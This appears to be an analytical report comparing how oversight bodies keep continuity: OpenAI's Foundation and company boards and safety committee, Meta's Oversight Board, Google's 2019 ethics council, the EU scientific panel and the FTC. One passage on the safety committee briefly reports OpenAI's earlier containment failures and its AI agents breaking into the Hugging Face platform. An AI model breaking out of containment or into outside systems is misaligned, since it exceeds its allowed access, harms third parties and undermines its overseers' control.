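In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to object after OpenAI accepted conditions.

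Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. OpenAI's *Our structure* adds that the Foundation can replace them at any time. Neither document sets a term or renewal limit for either board, or lets an outsider choose the Foundation's directors. The one-year term in the 2017 bylaws may still apply to the Foundation, or OpenAI may have changed it along with the maximum number of directors.

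OpenAI's shareholders have limited power to remove directors. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the change, cites a charter provision that lets shareholders remove a director with two-thirds of their votes. They can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. This protects directors from shareholders roughly as much as a classified board would, without staggered terms. The Foundation held 26% of the shares when the restructuring closed, so if it opposed a removal, the other shareholders would have needed about 90% of the remaining shares.

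The bigger weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. In July 2026 OpenAI added two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a former Anthropic trustee, to its own board only. If nobody left over the summer, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. When the Foundation considers replacing the company's directors, most of those voting are deciding on their own seats. A dispute that drove out several of the shared directors would also deprive both boards of experience at once.

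Dismissing the chief executive has become harder as well. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), a blog's account of documents from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reported that dismissal now requires two-thirds of the company directors who are not employees. Before the restructuring, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. There are eight such company directors, so the new rule requires six votes. A simple majority of the Foundation's 11 directors would also be six, but the new rule excludes the two who serve only the Foundation and so have no duty to the company's investors. Those two could still help form a Foundation majority to replace the company's directors, and the new directors could then dismiss the chief executive.

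Under the restructuring, a public official also watches over changes to the Foundation's powers, which Anthropic's trust lacks. California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up its sole right to appoint company directors. Members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and officials who attend those meetings will remember what OpenAI told them even if board members have since left. The attorney general can't fill a seat, but can sue if the directors neglect their duties.

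### OpenAI's safety committee

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over AI models of any body in this comparison. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

When the board created the committee in May 2024, Taylor chaired it and Altman was a member, according to OpenAI (2024). That September, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, replaced Taylor as chair, and Altman left the committee. The attorneys general later required the chair to sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The chair may still observe all the company's board meetings and must receive the same information as the company's directors.

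The California agreement sets no term for the chair or the members. For almost a year after the restructuring, Kolter was the only director who met the agreement's requirement for the chair. If he had resigned suddenly, the Foundation would have had to find a new director or persuade a sitting one to give up a seat on the company's board. Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, is now a possible successor.

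Both states had required the Foundation to have a second director who sits only on its own board within a year. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the condition as requiring at least two directors, including the chair, to stay off the company's board. Christiano's appointment satisfies that version. California's wording refers to "at least one current" director of the nonprofit besides the chair, which could mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. Christiano was not on the board then.

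Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had formally asked for model delays twice, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people to make grants. The group also could not tell whether the committee knew of OpenAI's earlier containment failures before the company's AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July. Without its own staff, a committee of part-time directors has to rely on the company to report incidents and on its members to remember what the company told them.

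### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews content decisions, such as whether Facebook or Instagram was right to take down a post. It has ruled on AI-generated images, but it has no authority over how Meta develops or releases AI models. Even so, its rules on appointments and money are more thorough than those of most oversight bodies that companies create.

The Oversight Board's 2019 charter allows each member up to three three-year terms, or nine years in total. Facebook (now Meta) chose four co-chairs and worked with them to pick the other members. They announced the first 20 members in May 2020. For later appointments, a committee of sitting members selects candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust appoint them. The company and the public can suggest candidates. The trustees may remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how that member decided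 a case.

Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and in 2022 promised another $150 million. The trust pays for the members and for a full-time staff, who work for a company separate from Meta. The staff can keep the files and brief new members without depending on Meta for promotions. But Meta chose the first trustees, and it decides whether to contribute more when the money runs low.

The board's early turnover was low. Pamela Karlan, a law professor, left for the US Justice Department in early 2021, after less than a year. Suzanne Nossel, who then led the writers' organisation PEN America, replaced her about two months later, much faster than Anthropic's trust has filled its vacancies. Three more members joined in 2022. Most of the first 20 members stayed beyond May 2023, when a three-year term counted from when they were announced would have ended.

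The board's size also helps preserve knowledge of past cases. The charter expected the board to grow to about 40 members, and it has stayed at roughly half that. That still leaves about 20 people who can remember a case, compared with two or three on a five-member board with half its seats filled.

The three-term limit could eventually force a group of members out at once, which short terms have not done. If the first members all began in May 2020 and the trustees keep renewing them, those who remain will all reach the nine-year limit in May 2029. State legislatures with term limits lost large groups of experienced members in the same way. The trustees could avoid this by not renewing some members after two terms.

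Giving board members secure terms also doesn't oblige a company to consult them. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting its Oversight Board, though it had left every member in place. The board later criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily.

### Google's council of 2019

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight outside experts to advise it on the ethics of AI. They were to meet four times, starting in April, and serve until the end of the year, so their terms were all due to end on the same day, after about nine months.

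One of the eight, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined the role within days. Another was Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after the announcement and before it had met.

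Staggered five-year terms would have made no difference, because Google had created the council with a blog post and could end it the same way, without anyone else's consent. The dispute concerned only one or two of the eight seats, so the other members might have settled it and carried on if the council had had its own procedure for challenging an appointment. Without one, Google had to defend James, remove her or abandon the project, and it chose the last.

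Anthropic's trust is much harder to dissolve, since stockholders need either the trustees' consent or a large supermajority.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to appoint a scientific panel of experts who are independent of AI developers. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, and can formally alert the office to a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. It can't stop a release or replace a company's directors.

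A regulation that the European Commission adopted in March 2025 provides for a panel of up to 60 members with renewable 24-month terms. The Commission took applications until September 2025, so nobody will complete a first term before autumn 2027, and the panel's turnover at renewal is still unknown.

If the Commission appoints most of the experts at once, their terms will end at about the same time. In principle, it could then replace nearly the whole panel every two years, and could use this to remove experts who raised more alarms than it wanted. It would also lose the experts who had followed particular models longest. The panel should lose less institutional memory than a five-person board would, because the AI Office supports it with permanent staff and deals with the companies every day.

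The Commission's expert groups often keep a reserve list of qualified applicants who did not get a seat. When someone resigns, the Commission can appoint a replacement from the list without starting a new search. Anthropic's trust could keep a similar list with little extra work by asking its other finalists whether they would be willing to serve later. Some would have taken other jobs by then, so the trust would need to check again for conflicts of interest.

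### The Federal Trade Commission and Trump v. Slaughter

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer-protection law. It can investigate companies that make AI models, but it doesn't license the models. It was examining OpenAI's handling of data in 2023, and Altman cited that inquiry when he objected to Toner's paper.

The commission has elaborate protections for continuity. Congress gave the first five commissioners terms of three, four, five, six and seven years, and all later terms last seven. One term ends in each of five successive years, then none for two years. Anyone who replaces a commissioner who leaves early serves only the rest of that term, and commissioners whose terms have ended can stay until a successor arrives. The president appoints commissioners with the Senate's approval. A president who waited for terms to end would need between two and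 five years to fill three seats.

Besides staggering commissioners' terms, the law let a president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. Slaughter had about four and a half years left in her term.

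The dismissals removed the commission's Democratic minority, whose members could have published dissents and questioned the staff's work from inside. Trump did not need the dismissals to gain a majority, because the commission had two Republicans, two Democrats and an empty seat, which a third Republican filled in April.

A limit on party membership did not protect those seats either. *U.S. Supreme Court Allows President to Remove FTC Commissioners* (2026) notes that no more than three of the five commissioners can belong to the same party. The rule does not guarantee the other party any seats, because a president can leave the remaining two empty. Slaughter's dismissal removed the commission's last Democrat.

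Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to Lathrop GPM's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Law Barring Termination of FTC Commissioners Without Cause*, the Court reasoned that a president needs subordinates he can trust and must be able to remove them so that they remain accountable to him. The decision overturned a nearly century-old precedent that, according to the ABA Journal, had also protected the leaders of roughly two dozen other agencies.

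The Supreme Court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, differently. In a separate ruling the same day, it found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a chance to argue her case before dismissing her (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The ruling was narrow, but it means that a president who wants to remove a governor must follow a procedure.

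An FTC commissioner's seven-year term now sets the date when a successor is due, but doesn't guarantee any minimum length of service. Staggering still spreads out the dates when terms ordinarily expire, but it slows a president's replacement of commissioners only if the president chooses to respect it. A one-year term that nobody could cut short would give a commissioner more security than a seven-year term that the president could end at any time.

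The decision rests on the president's constitutional powers, so it does not apply to a private trust or a company's board. Their founding documents can still protect members from dismissal.

### How the bodies compare

The table sets out each body's rules and what has happened to its continuity.

| Body | Term and renewal limit | Who appoints | Who can remove members or close the body | Continuity so far |
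|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, now the Foundation's | One year with no limit under the 2017 bylaws; the 2025 agreement with California gives neither | Sitting directors | Sitting directors could remove a colleague at will under the 2017 bylaws | One of six directors stayed in November 2023 |
| OpenAI's company board | The 2025 agreement gives neither | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board at any time; shareholders by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of directors a year | Shares most of its members with the Foundation |
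| Meta's Oversight Board | Three years, at most three terms | Trustees, from candidates whom sitting members select | Trustees, for breaches of the code of conduct | Most of the first 20 members stayed past three years |
| Google's 2019 council | Until the end of 2019 | Google | Google | Closed after nine days |
| EU scientific panel | 24 months, renewable | European Commission | Closing it would require a change to the AI Act | No full term can end before autumn 2027 |
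| Federal Trade Commission | Seven years, staggered, no limit | President, with the Senate's approval | President, at will | Lost both Democrats in March 2025 |

None of these bodies has lost most of its members because their terms ended together. OpenAI's directors left under pressure, Google closed its council, and the president dismissed the FTC's Democrats. Most departures from Anthropic's trust were resignations. The sample is tiny and several of the bodies are young, so this doesn't prove that shared end dates are safe. The EU panel's renewals in 2027 and the Oversight Board's nine-year limit in 2029 will be better tests.

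Employees decided the outcome at OpenAI and Google, although neither company's rules gave them a vote. Their threat to leave worked within days, faster than any schedule of terms could have changed the membership. Anthropic now gives its employees a formal vote in some disputes over one of the trust's directors. The vote might turn the same pressure into a slower, more orderly process, but employees could still threaten to quit over something else.

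Empty seats also gave more power to the remaining members. With three seats vacant, four people were enough to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, and with its Democratic seats vacant, the FTC had no Democrats to dissent. In both cases, the people who could have filled the seats either disagreed about whom to choose or did not want to fill them. A deadline for filling each vacancy, after which an outsider would choose, would have addressed both problems.

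The Oversight Board and the EU panel have permanent staff to preserve what departing members knew. OpenAI's outgoing directors had to rely on D'Angelo for this, and they had to negotiate to keep him on the board during a revolt. A rule requiring at least two directors to remain through any change of membership would have strengthened their case, though it could not have forced anyone to stay.
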